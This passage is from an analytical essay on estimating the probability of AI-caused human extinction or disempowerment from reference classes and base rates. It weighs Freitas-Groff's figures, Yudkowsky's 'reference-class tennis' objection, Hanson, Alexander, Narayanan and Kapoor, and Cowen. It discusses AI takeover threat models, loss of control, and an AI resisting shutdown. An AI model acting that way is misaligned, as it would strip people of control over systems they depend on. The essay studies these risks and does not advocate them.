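| A predatory mammal on an island | Added chance that a given bird species dies out | 0.58% |
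| An average primate species | The 50% divided by 450 | 0.11% |
| A plant-eating mammal on an island | Added chance that a given bird species dies out | 0 |

He divided by 8 and by 450 because there are eight species of great ape and about 450 of primate, and as far as he knows only humans have caused widespread extinctions. The estimate falls from 50% to 0.11% only because more species are counted as intelligent newcomers. Someone who thinks AGI would stand out from earlier machines the way humans stand out from other apes will prefer the 50% estimate.

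He also had to convert thousands of years of human history into fifty years of AGI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would act as slowly as a biological species, in which case it would cause no extinctions in that time. He gave the other half to the assumption that AGI would do as much damage as humans did once it had performed as many computations as they had. This conversion is guesswork, and the resulting mean is 6.69% in his summary but 8.24% in the detailed section.

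The record of large-animal extinctions may help show whether it matters how suddenly AI arrives. In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of the large animals disappeared, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff likens the sudden arrivals to the worry that AI could become far more capable very quickly. However, researchers still dispute how many of those animals a changing climate would have killed anyway.

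The comparison has other weaknesses. It treats the share of species that died out as the chance that one particular species will. Large animals that breed slowly were unusually easy to wipe out, while rats and pigeons thrived as humans spread. Humans number eight billion and live almost everywhere. People will also design AGI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed. Freitas-Groff accepts that this could make his figures too high, but he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because an AGI might use its intelligence to improve itself.

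### Recalls and accidents

Freitas-Groff gave much less weight to two other classes, one of which was product defects. Of the new drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, 1.35% later left the market for safety reasons, and he calculated that 58.5% of car models face a recall within fifty years. A recall usually means a part needs replacing, so the car figure is weak evidence about extinction.

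The other class was accidents with existing AI systems. He fitted several curves to reported deaths and extended them to eight billion deaths. Some curves gave a yearly chance of zero, and the highest estimate was about 1 in 9,600. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he advises great skepticism about the results.

### Combining the classes

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes. The arithmetic mean of his estimates across the classes is 3.75%, and the geometric mean is 0.032%.

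An example with only the three main classes shows why the two averages are so far apart. Suppose someone gives known risks a weight of 0.6, inventions 0.3 and species 0.1, and uses the arithmetic mean from each class. The weighted arithmetic mean is

0.6 × 0.00539% + 0.3 × 3.94% + 0.1 × 6.69% ≈ 1.85%.

To get the geometric mean, raise each probability to the power of its weight and multiply:

0.0000539^0.6 × 0.0394^0.3 × 0.0669^0.1 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%.

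Those weights are invented. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to species and the next most to known risks. The second row of this table follows his order, but its numbers are also invented.

| Known risks | Inventions | Species | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.85% | 0.08% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.4% | 0.75% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the classes with high figures. If the figure for known risks were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would stay at 1.85%, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.08% to 0.02%. A zero for any class would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest figure in the class.

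If a class's weight is the chance that it is the right guide to AGI, the arithmetic mean is correct. A 10% chance that the right figure is 6.69% contributes 0.67% by itself, so the total can't be as low as 0.08%. The case for the geometric mean comes from pooling several people's forecasts, which is what Jaime Sevilla, whom Freitas-Groff cites, recommends it for. It is unclear why the same rule should apply to reference classes. Critics can fairly object, though, that with the arithmetic mean, anyone can raise the estimate by thinking of a frightening comparison. Even if the comparison is weak, a new class with a figure of 50% and a weight of 0.1 adds five percentage points.

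The choice matters a great deal for Hubinger's forecast. For the first ten years of superhuman AGI, Freitas-Groff's averages are 1.04% and 0.0071%. Someone who starts from 1.04% needs evidence about 11 times likelier if the danger is real than if it is not to reach 10%. Someone who starts from 0.0071% needs evidence about 1,600 times likelier. (This is generous to Hubinger, whose ten years have begun before anyone has built such a system.)

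### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff's estimates for control of resources range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These are much higher than his estimates for extinction. The size of the gap surprised him, but part of the explanation is that although inventions have often transformed society, none has caused human extinction.

He included governments and companies as a class because they combine many minds and can do things no individual could. Government spending, for example, equals about 44% of the American economy. For AI itself, he extended consultants' forecasts of automation and got an average of about 30% of the economy after fifty years.

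These percentages are mostly shares, not probabilities. An economy in which AI does a quarter of the work on people's instructions could be a very good one, and citizens can vote out the government that taxes them. In an AI catastrophe, the control would have to be permanent and against people's wishes, which neither the tax figures nor the automation forecasts measure. Freitas-Groff says the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment should lie between his two sets of figures. He thinks a world where AI subjugates people by force or manipulation could be ten times as likely as extinction, but he did not base that number on a historical record.

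### Classes that people use in debate

People arguing about AI usually name only one reference class. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes a writer on the forum Less Wrong, known as taw, who dismissed the idea of a "singularity", a runaway increase in machine intelligence. Taw grouped it with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that none of those had ever come true.

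Nobody has published a count to support this 0%. Even a hundred failures would leave an estimate of 0.5%, and the estimate also depends on what counts as a new world. For example, someone who predicted in 1750 that machines would make ordinary workers many times richer would have been right.

The economist Robin Hanson used a different class, sudden increases in the rate of growth. Yudkowsky lists the figures behind it.

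| What was growing | When it began | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | About 550 million years ago | 34 million years |
| The number of human hunters | About 2 million years ago | 230,000 years |
| The number of farmers | About 4700 BC | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where Hanson set out the argument, puts the speed-up from farming to industry at about 60 times. The change from hunting to farming was larger, about 270 times on the figures above. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson says that another change on the same pattern would make growth 60 to 250 times as fast, so that the world economy would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those numbers actually gives three weeks to three months.)

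Hanson also tried to predict when this would happen. The hunting era lasted nearly nine doublings and the farming era about seven and a half. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he says that another transition is already overdue by this count, and he expects one within a century or so. He thinks the transition would take about five years. In another post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he says that each earlier transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double.

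The transitions to farming and industry are good evidence that growth can change abruptly, which taw's class leaves out, but they are poor evidence about catastrophe. Although humanity survived both, two cases without an extinction still give an estimated 16.7% risk of extinction in the next. Two transitions also give little reason to expect the next one to be the same size.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander suggested the most alarming class, which is the dozen or so early human species that gave rise to a more intelligent successor. The successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI and that society should go ahead with it. He offered the class in reply to an argument a defender of Cowen might make, that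 the base rate is about 0% because none of about a hundred major inventions since farming has killed humanity.

The formula for combining a prior with a count gives a 0.5% risk if the reference class is a hundred harmless inventions, and 96% if it is twelve extinctions out of twelve. Alexander did not believe the 96%, and his own estimate was 33%. He wanted to show that a base rate proves nothing without an argument for using that reference class over another.

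The dozen cases are weaker evidence than they seem. When one species gradually evolves into another, the older one disappears without being killed off, so Freitas-Groff left such cases out of his own count. Fossils from Kenya also suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* coexisted in the same region for several hundred thousand years. The Neanderthals are a better example of displacement, although some had children with modern humans, and many people alive today carry their DNA.

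### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky called this exchange of rival classes "reference-class tennis." He accepts that the outside view works well for some problems. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They told researchers that they had also finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline. That experience would have given them a more accurate prediction than their plans for the new essay did.

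Yudkowsky compares predicting when a student will finish an essay to drawing balls from a barrel, because each new essay resembles the earlier ones as closely as they resemble one another, and the same habits delay them all. He argues that self-improving AI has no comparable set of past cases. Farming, the evolution of brains and the prophecies of Daniel differ from AI at least as much as they differ from one another. The evidence for trusting the outside view comes from homework, and he does not think it applies to AI.

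To make the point, he offered his own class, made up of the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Both changed how complex things come to exist, and anyone who had expected the world to carry on much as before would have been badly wrong. But he didn't want to rely on this class either. If an AI suddenly improves itself, people will say afterwards that it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens, they will say it was like the prophecies. Nobody can tell in advance which comparison will look obvious later. He preferred to reason about causes and draw only weak, vague conclusions.

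Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent far more time on the subject than a single extrapolation would suggest. He said that inside and outside views differ by degree, since outside views tend to use categories that have already proved useful, while inside views tend to use newer ideas and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson does not usually try to stop the argument, but said Hanson had done so in his 2008 post by treating any appeal to special circumstances as an excuse.

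Yudkowsky is right that success in forecasting homework doesn't justify confidence in a forecast about AI. But his alternative also limits what his own side can claim. It allows vague conclusions such as "Some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly", which is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Anyone who gives a figure like Hubinger's is claiming to know more than Yudkowsky's alternative allows.

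### Using several classes at once

Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but doesn't rule out using reference classes. He says some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of estimates shows what range is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given number. His highest ten-year figure is 0.011% for known risks, 5.9% for inventions and 16.5% for displaced species, the class based on human effects on other animals. Of these three, only displaced species can produce Hubinger's 10% without further argument. A critic who wants a figure below 0.1% must rely just as heavily on asteroids and other known risks.

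Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends using several outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own general liking for Asian food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet, knowing how the fruit works is a good reason to depart from all three. He also suggests that people stop saying "the outside view", because the phrase implies there is only one.

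His method prevents anyone from settling the question by naming a single reference class, but it does not determine how much weight each class should get. A diner can learn from past meals whether the friend or the reviews are more reliable, but we have no past AGIs to learn from when weighing asteroids against mammoths. People who disagree about AI will therefore probably disagree about the weights as well, though the method still helps them find out where they disagree.

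### What makes one class better than another

Muehlhauser's main test of a reference class is whether its cases have causes similar to those of the new case. His example is the speed of computer processors. Single processors got faster for decades, through several changes in how engineers built them, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have expected the trend to continue. It broke down around 2004 because of power and heat problems that a forecaster who considered the physics had reason to expect.

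A researcher who later checked this for Muehlhauser found a more mixed record. Industry planners had warned in their reports that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005, and they had identified the right causes. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would stall, and the planners kept publishing speed targets that were far too high until 2007. The engineers understood the mechanism well enough to know where problems might arise, but not whether they would overcome them.

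On this test, displaced species are a better match for the feared kind of AI than asteroids are, because the danger comes from something that pursues its own ends and can respond to resistance. A skeptic who thinks AI systems are only tools will see no common mechanism and prefer inventions as the reference class. The choice of class then depends on what AI systems will be like, an inside-view question that the outside view was supposed to set aside.

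A class is also more trustworthy if the researcher fixes the membership rule before looking at the outcomes. Freitas-Groff chose threatening inventions by asking whether he could imagine a disaster, although he already knew that none had occurred. He reduced the problem by publishing several counts. A stricter researcher could ask people who don't know the study's purpose to search old scientific journals for every technology that experts of the day thought might kill most of humanity. Mazur's study of health warnings came close to this, because he took his cases from a catalog someone else had compiled.

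A reference class also needs enough independent cases. With no extinctions on record, it takes 50 cases to push the estimate below 1%, so Freitas-Groff's 81 individual inventions are enough to do that but his nine categories are not. Nearly all the extinctions of large animals involved humans, so although many species died out, they amount to one case of what a much more intelligent species does to the others.

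These tests often conflict, since a closer match usually leaves fewer cases. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the most specific class for which we have a reliable and fairly precise frequency. AGI would be both an invention and a newcomer more capable than the species already here. The class that matters most is the overlap of those two, inventions more capable than their inventors, which has no members yet.

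In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn disputes the view that nobody can draw a conclusion when two classes are relevant and the frequency in their overlap is unknown. Thorn says this view is widely held among philosophers who follow Reichenbach. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* suggests requiring a model's predictions to match the records of many overlapping classes at once, an approach borrowed from research on fairness in algorithms. This works best with many past outcomes to check against, as a bank has for loans, but there are far fewer relevant outcomes for AGI.

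*Multitudinous outside views* argues against using a poor reference class merely because no better one can be found. Someone who accepts this might reject the mammoth, asteroid and prophecy classes alike. They would then have only the inside view, and would need some other reason to trust an estimate as precise as 10% or 0.1%.

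## Whether an unprecedented technology can have a base rate

People may reject mammoths, asteroids and prophecies as guides to AI because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem since the nineteenth century, and it arises even for ordinary events.

### The reference class problem

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the English logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with consumption who is thinking of living in Madeira. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living there, but nine out of ten people with consumption are better off. Both figures can be true, and Smith belongs to both groups, so whether the odds favor his moving depends on which group is used.

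Counting only Englishmen with consumption doesn't solve the problem, because Smith's age, job and family history could matter too. Each added detail makes the group more like him but smaller, until he is its only member. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable figures helps a doctor who has thousands of patients on file, but it doesn't help with AI because the narrowest class is empty.

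Hubinger could reply that his 10% is a degree of belief, not a frequency, and so needs no reference class. But Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main theories of probability face the problem, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. A theory can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent, but they can be consistent whether the person puts the risk at 0.001% or 99%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the real question is which facts should limit what a person believes.

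Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to a condition. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he has consumption are then different numbers that don't conflict. Hájek concedes that Smith still doesn't know which one to act on.

The reference class problem affects every case, so it can't by itself discredit base rates for AI. Insurers face it whenever they price a policy, and they stay in business because their reasonable choices of class give similar estimates. For AI, however, Freitas-Groff found that the choice can change the estimate more than a thousandfold.

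### How different a new case can be

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view only when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other, as with the students' essays. Statisticians call a similar idea exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if swapping any two of them would not change what someone expects. The formula 0.5/(n + 1) assumes this, so a hundred harmless inventions imply a risk of about 0.5% for AI only if AI is exchangeable with inventions such as the telegraph.

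Critics replied that broad trends often continue through events that seem to break them. People expected growth to stop when coal seams ran low in the 1890s, and again during the food scares of the 1960s. A forecast based only on other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have put growth at 2% or 3% a year, and would have been right. Yudkowsky answered that these examples were chosen because things turned out as they had before. He asked what people could have predicted from past cases about nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the internet. One critic responded that none of those had changed the long-run rate of growth.

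Both can be right, because the historical record may predict the growth of a whole economy well but the effects of a particular invention poorly. This is a problem for estimates of extinction risk, since a single invention would be enough to end every long-run trend.

Similarity is also a matter of degree. Suppose someone's inside-view estimate is 10%, and they think there is a 30% chance that AI belongs with the hundred harmless inventions. If it doesn't, they consider the record irrelevant. Their estimate is then

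0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 7.2%.

If they raise that 30% to 90%, the estimate falls to about 1.5%. A critic who relies on the record therefore has to show that AI is very similar to earlier inventions, because a moderate resemblance lowers Hubinger's figure only slightly.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think extinction from AI resembles past events too little to support any probability estimate. They rank forecasts by how closely the process behind the new event resembles the one behind past events. Coin tosses are the closest match. Car accidents come next, since choosing a different set of past drivers might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political upheavals are a weaker match, and extinction from AI is weaker still. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinctions,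 the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes because none helps to judge whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this does not help them judge whether people would stay in control of it.

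They object to governments using probabilities of unique events to restrict what people may do, but they don't object in principle to estimating such probabilities or to forecasting as an academic exercise.

### Why novelty may matter less than it seems

The best-known defense of base rates for new events is Philip Tetlock's example of "Grexit", Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left the currency. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Tetlock says a forecaster could still treat Grexit as a failed negotiation, as a country withdrawing from an international agreement or, more narrowly, as a forced change of currency. He thinks the same approach works for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

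Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even these events are far less unusual than extinction from AI. Each of Tetlock's classes also covers the whole event, while the classes people propose for AI cover separate parts of it. For AI to cause extinction, somebody has to build a sufficiently powerful system, people have to lose control of it, and the loss of control has to kill everyone. Scored forecasts of technology are relevant to the first step, and displaced species may be relevant to the third. There is hardly any record of the second beyond incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

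Records for only two of the steps could still set an upper limit on the total risk. If we estimated from them a 50% chance for the first step and a 20% chance for the third, the risk of extinction could be no higher than 10%, whatever the chance of losing control. These figures are invented, and the record of displaced species is too disputed to give a reliable figure for the third step. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection doesn't rule out partial estimates of this kind.

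Some defenders of relying on past experience cite the philosopher David Hume, who argued that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that gunpowder explodes. If Hume was right, the inside view also depends on past cases. Someone who predicts that an AI system will resist being switched off is drawing on what they know about people, animals and existing software. If AI is too new for base rates from past cases to apply, it may also be too new for predictions based on this informal knowledge.

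Hume also warned against reasoning that would "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset it. His modern admirers apply this warning to long theoretical arguments for AI catastrophe. It applies equally to long arguments that AI will be safe, so it is a reason to treat any estimate as tentative, not to choose a low one.

People have called earlier technologies unprecedented too. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that the power of the atom had changed everything except the way people think. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history has been wrong. So a skeptic can treat "this technology is like nothing before it" as a kind of claim with a poor record.

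Yet some of those claims were correct in the way that mattered. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. His experience was with chemical explosives, and the new bomb worked by a different process. Every technology is new in some respect, so the question is whether AI is new in a respect that affects how dangerous it is.

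### One name for many methods

Many people who appeal to the outside view haven't counted any cases. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the methods he had heard people call the outside view, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, trusting a survey of experts, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. He put one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive on both his outside-view list and his inside-view list.

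He worries that the other methods get undeserved credibility from research that tested only counting similar cases. For example, someone who suspects that people who worry about AI exaggerate the risk may lower their own estimate and call this the outside view. But they chose the size of the correction by intuition, and may not have asked whether other biases push the estimate the opposite way.

Kokotajlo's post opens with someone's claim that because no one has ever seen an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid rise in the power of AI), any attempt to understand one has to use the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if people had seen many takeoffs.

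Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method instead. One reviewer found this too strict, since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism" without giving them up. The reviewer suggested asking people what they mean, which Kokotajlo called very sensible, though he stood by his own advice. Another reader kept "outside view" and "inside view" for a broader contrast between looking for patterns and looking at mechanisms. On any of these views, someone who says that the outside view makes AI catastrophe unlikely should be able to name the cases they counted, because otherwise they are probably reporting that the idea seems strange to them.

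### Whether a track record can expose an overestimate

If no historical record or theory supports a probability estimate, people might still trust it because the forecaster has been right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this reasoning fails for rare events, because a track record can't reveal that a forecaster overestimates their probability.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

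A judge uses the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Call G's lowest forecast ε. The floor matters only for events whose true probability p is below ε. On one of these events, F's expected lead is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

This averages about ε/4. Such events are a fraction ε of the total, so F's average lead over all events is ε²/4, or 0.000025 when ε is 1%.

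Luck easily hides so small a lead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the random error in the average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). It shrinks to the size of F's lead when

N = 0.1 / 0.000025² = 160 million.

That matches their answer, which is on the order of a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance that F outscores G. The Brier score, another common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under this score, F's average lead is only ε³/3, and they calculate that the judge would need on the order of a trillion forecasts.

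The numbers are this large only if F and G predict different events. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. By the same kind of calculation, about 110,000 questions are then enough under the logarithmic rule. If the judge uses only the questions on which F's forecast was below 1%, about 1,100 are enough.

Larger errors are easier to find. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if G's 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call a systematic overestimate of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

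Narayanan and Kapoor's broader doubt remains, though. Judging forecasters this way requires hundreds of unlikely events that are settled within a few years, and a forecaster who is accurate about earthquakes and coups may still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the forecast, because success with elections doesn't show skill at predicting aliens. Choosing which past forecasts should count is another version of Venn's problem.

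### Biases in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction from AI are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also belong to or have ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. There is little evidence to correct people's existing views, and few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their minds, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others.

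Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the scoring rule inflates forecasts, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range in mind should report the higher end of it. Their footnote gives the more accurate answer, which is the average of the range. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible should report 0.505%. That is about half the top figure and about 50 times the bottom one, but it follows from the forecaster's beliefs, so the rule hasn't inflated it.

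Other biases would make estimates too low. *Is AI Optimism Just Hope and Handwaving?*, a personal newsletter, suggests that people forget how small yearly risks add up. It also suggests that a lifetime of stories about brave humans beating the odds leads people to expect a happy ending. Companies that sell AI have a financial reason to play down its dangers. Yudkowsky's research summary gives reasons to think that people underrate disasters they have never experienced.

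In another footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might underestimate the risk but say they find the reasons less persuasive. They omit those reasons because people who want to restrict AI must justify their high estimates. This is a poor way to estimate the risk, though it may be a fair rule for a political debate. Nobody knows how strong any of these biases are, so someone who corrects only for biases in one direction will get an estimate that depends on which direction they chose.

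### If no class fits

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class is usable, the mammoths and the dozen extinct human species can't be used as evidence, and a high estimate loses its best historical support. The hundred harmless inventions and the failed prophecies can't be used either, so a critic who accepts the argument can no longer say that catastrophe is unlikely because no technology has ever caused one.

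Someone with no base rate or other information might divide the probability evenly, but the answer would depend on how they list the possibilities. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander says that a person who knows nothing about a statement, such as the answer to the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance.

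If people treat every possible outcome as equally likely, they can lower the probability of extinction by listing more outcomes. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might all be long dead. If somebody lists a hundred such possibilities and only one involves killing humanity, the chance of extinction seems to be 1%, and someone who thinks of enough others could get it below 0.5%. Alexander uses this to mock the idea that AI catastrophe must be improbable because it is one future among many. His own 50% rule has the same weakness if people apply it to anything they can describe in more than one way. He doesn't apply it to AI, and says that anyone who gives a number other than 50% must be relying on something other than ignorance.

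Dividing the problem into steps doesn't remove the difficulty, because the probability of each step can still be chosen without using any facts about AI. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) comments on an article by three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who treat the ways humanity could survive AI as layers of protection. If there are four layers and each has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favor any outcome should assign a higher probability than one might at first, because of how the layers are related. In an invented case where the failure of the first layer raises the chance of failure for each of the other three to 70%, the chance that all four fail is 17%.

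Uncertainty puts some limit on how low an estimate can go. Anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that future evidence will justify an estimate of at least 5% can't consistently believe that the risk today is below 0.5%. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* concluded more generally that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That would lower the estimates of people who are nearly certain of doom, but Hubinger's 10% is already far from certainty.

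### Who has to make the case

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same uncertainty. He points out that nobody had any real idea what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring when they were first used. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, and thinks every specific scenario is unlikely. He also suggests that people grow more pessimistic the longer they imagine the future, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it would hold together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he supports AI safety research and has funded some.

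Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the inference that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He recalls that in early 2020, doctors found no studies on whether the new coronavirus spread between people and reassured the public that there was no evidence it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. The online essay *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* moves from uncertainty to reassurance in a similar way. It calls forecasts unknowable if they look more than a decade ahead and need several assumptions, and then sets extinction aside to concentrate on nearer harms.

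Alexander's objection works against Cowen's claim that extinction is a "distant possibility", a low estimate that no reference class supports. It works less well against Cowen's policy. Cowen considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers, in a passage Alexander doesn't quote, that staying on the ground isn't possible because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that people have to choose between uncertain futures, and that the one with AI at least offers something in return.

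Cowen's argument depends on other forecasts, even though it doesn't depend on AI being safe. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, thinks international cooperation won't work, and fears that waiting would let China take the lead. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, he shouldn't be very confident in these predictions either.

In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen also argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case, and he asked them for a mathematical model that others could test against data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* responds with an example from ten million years ago. Nobody could then have built a tested model in which the descendants of chimpanzees threatened the descendants of ground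 sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. A forecaster would have needed a speculative story in which apes invented weapons. The example is a good reason not to treat a missing model as evidence of safety, but it was chosen with hindsight, and nearly all other stories about the future of apes would have been false.

Cowen's demand combines two burdens that are easier to judge separately. Anyone who offers a probability owes a reason for it, whether it is 0.1% or 10%. A government that wants to restrict people owes a further justification. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* complains that philosophers who dismiss AI risk often leave unclear which burden they are addressing,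 because they don't say whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't.

One reader objected that uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's confident prediction that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

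Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what people assume about human behavior when they give a probability of AI catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, but AI risk exists only because of human activity. Forecasters also can't easily imagine AI development without any safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. Two people may therefore both say 10% when one assumes future precautions and the other leaves them out. A government deciding whether to adopt a precaution needs to know how much it would change the risk, which it can't learn from either estimate.
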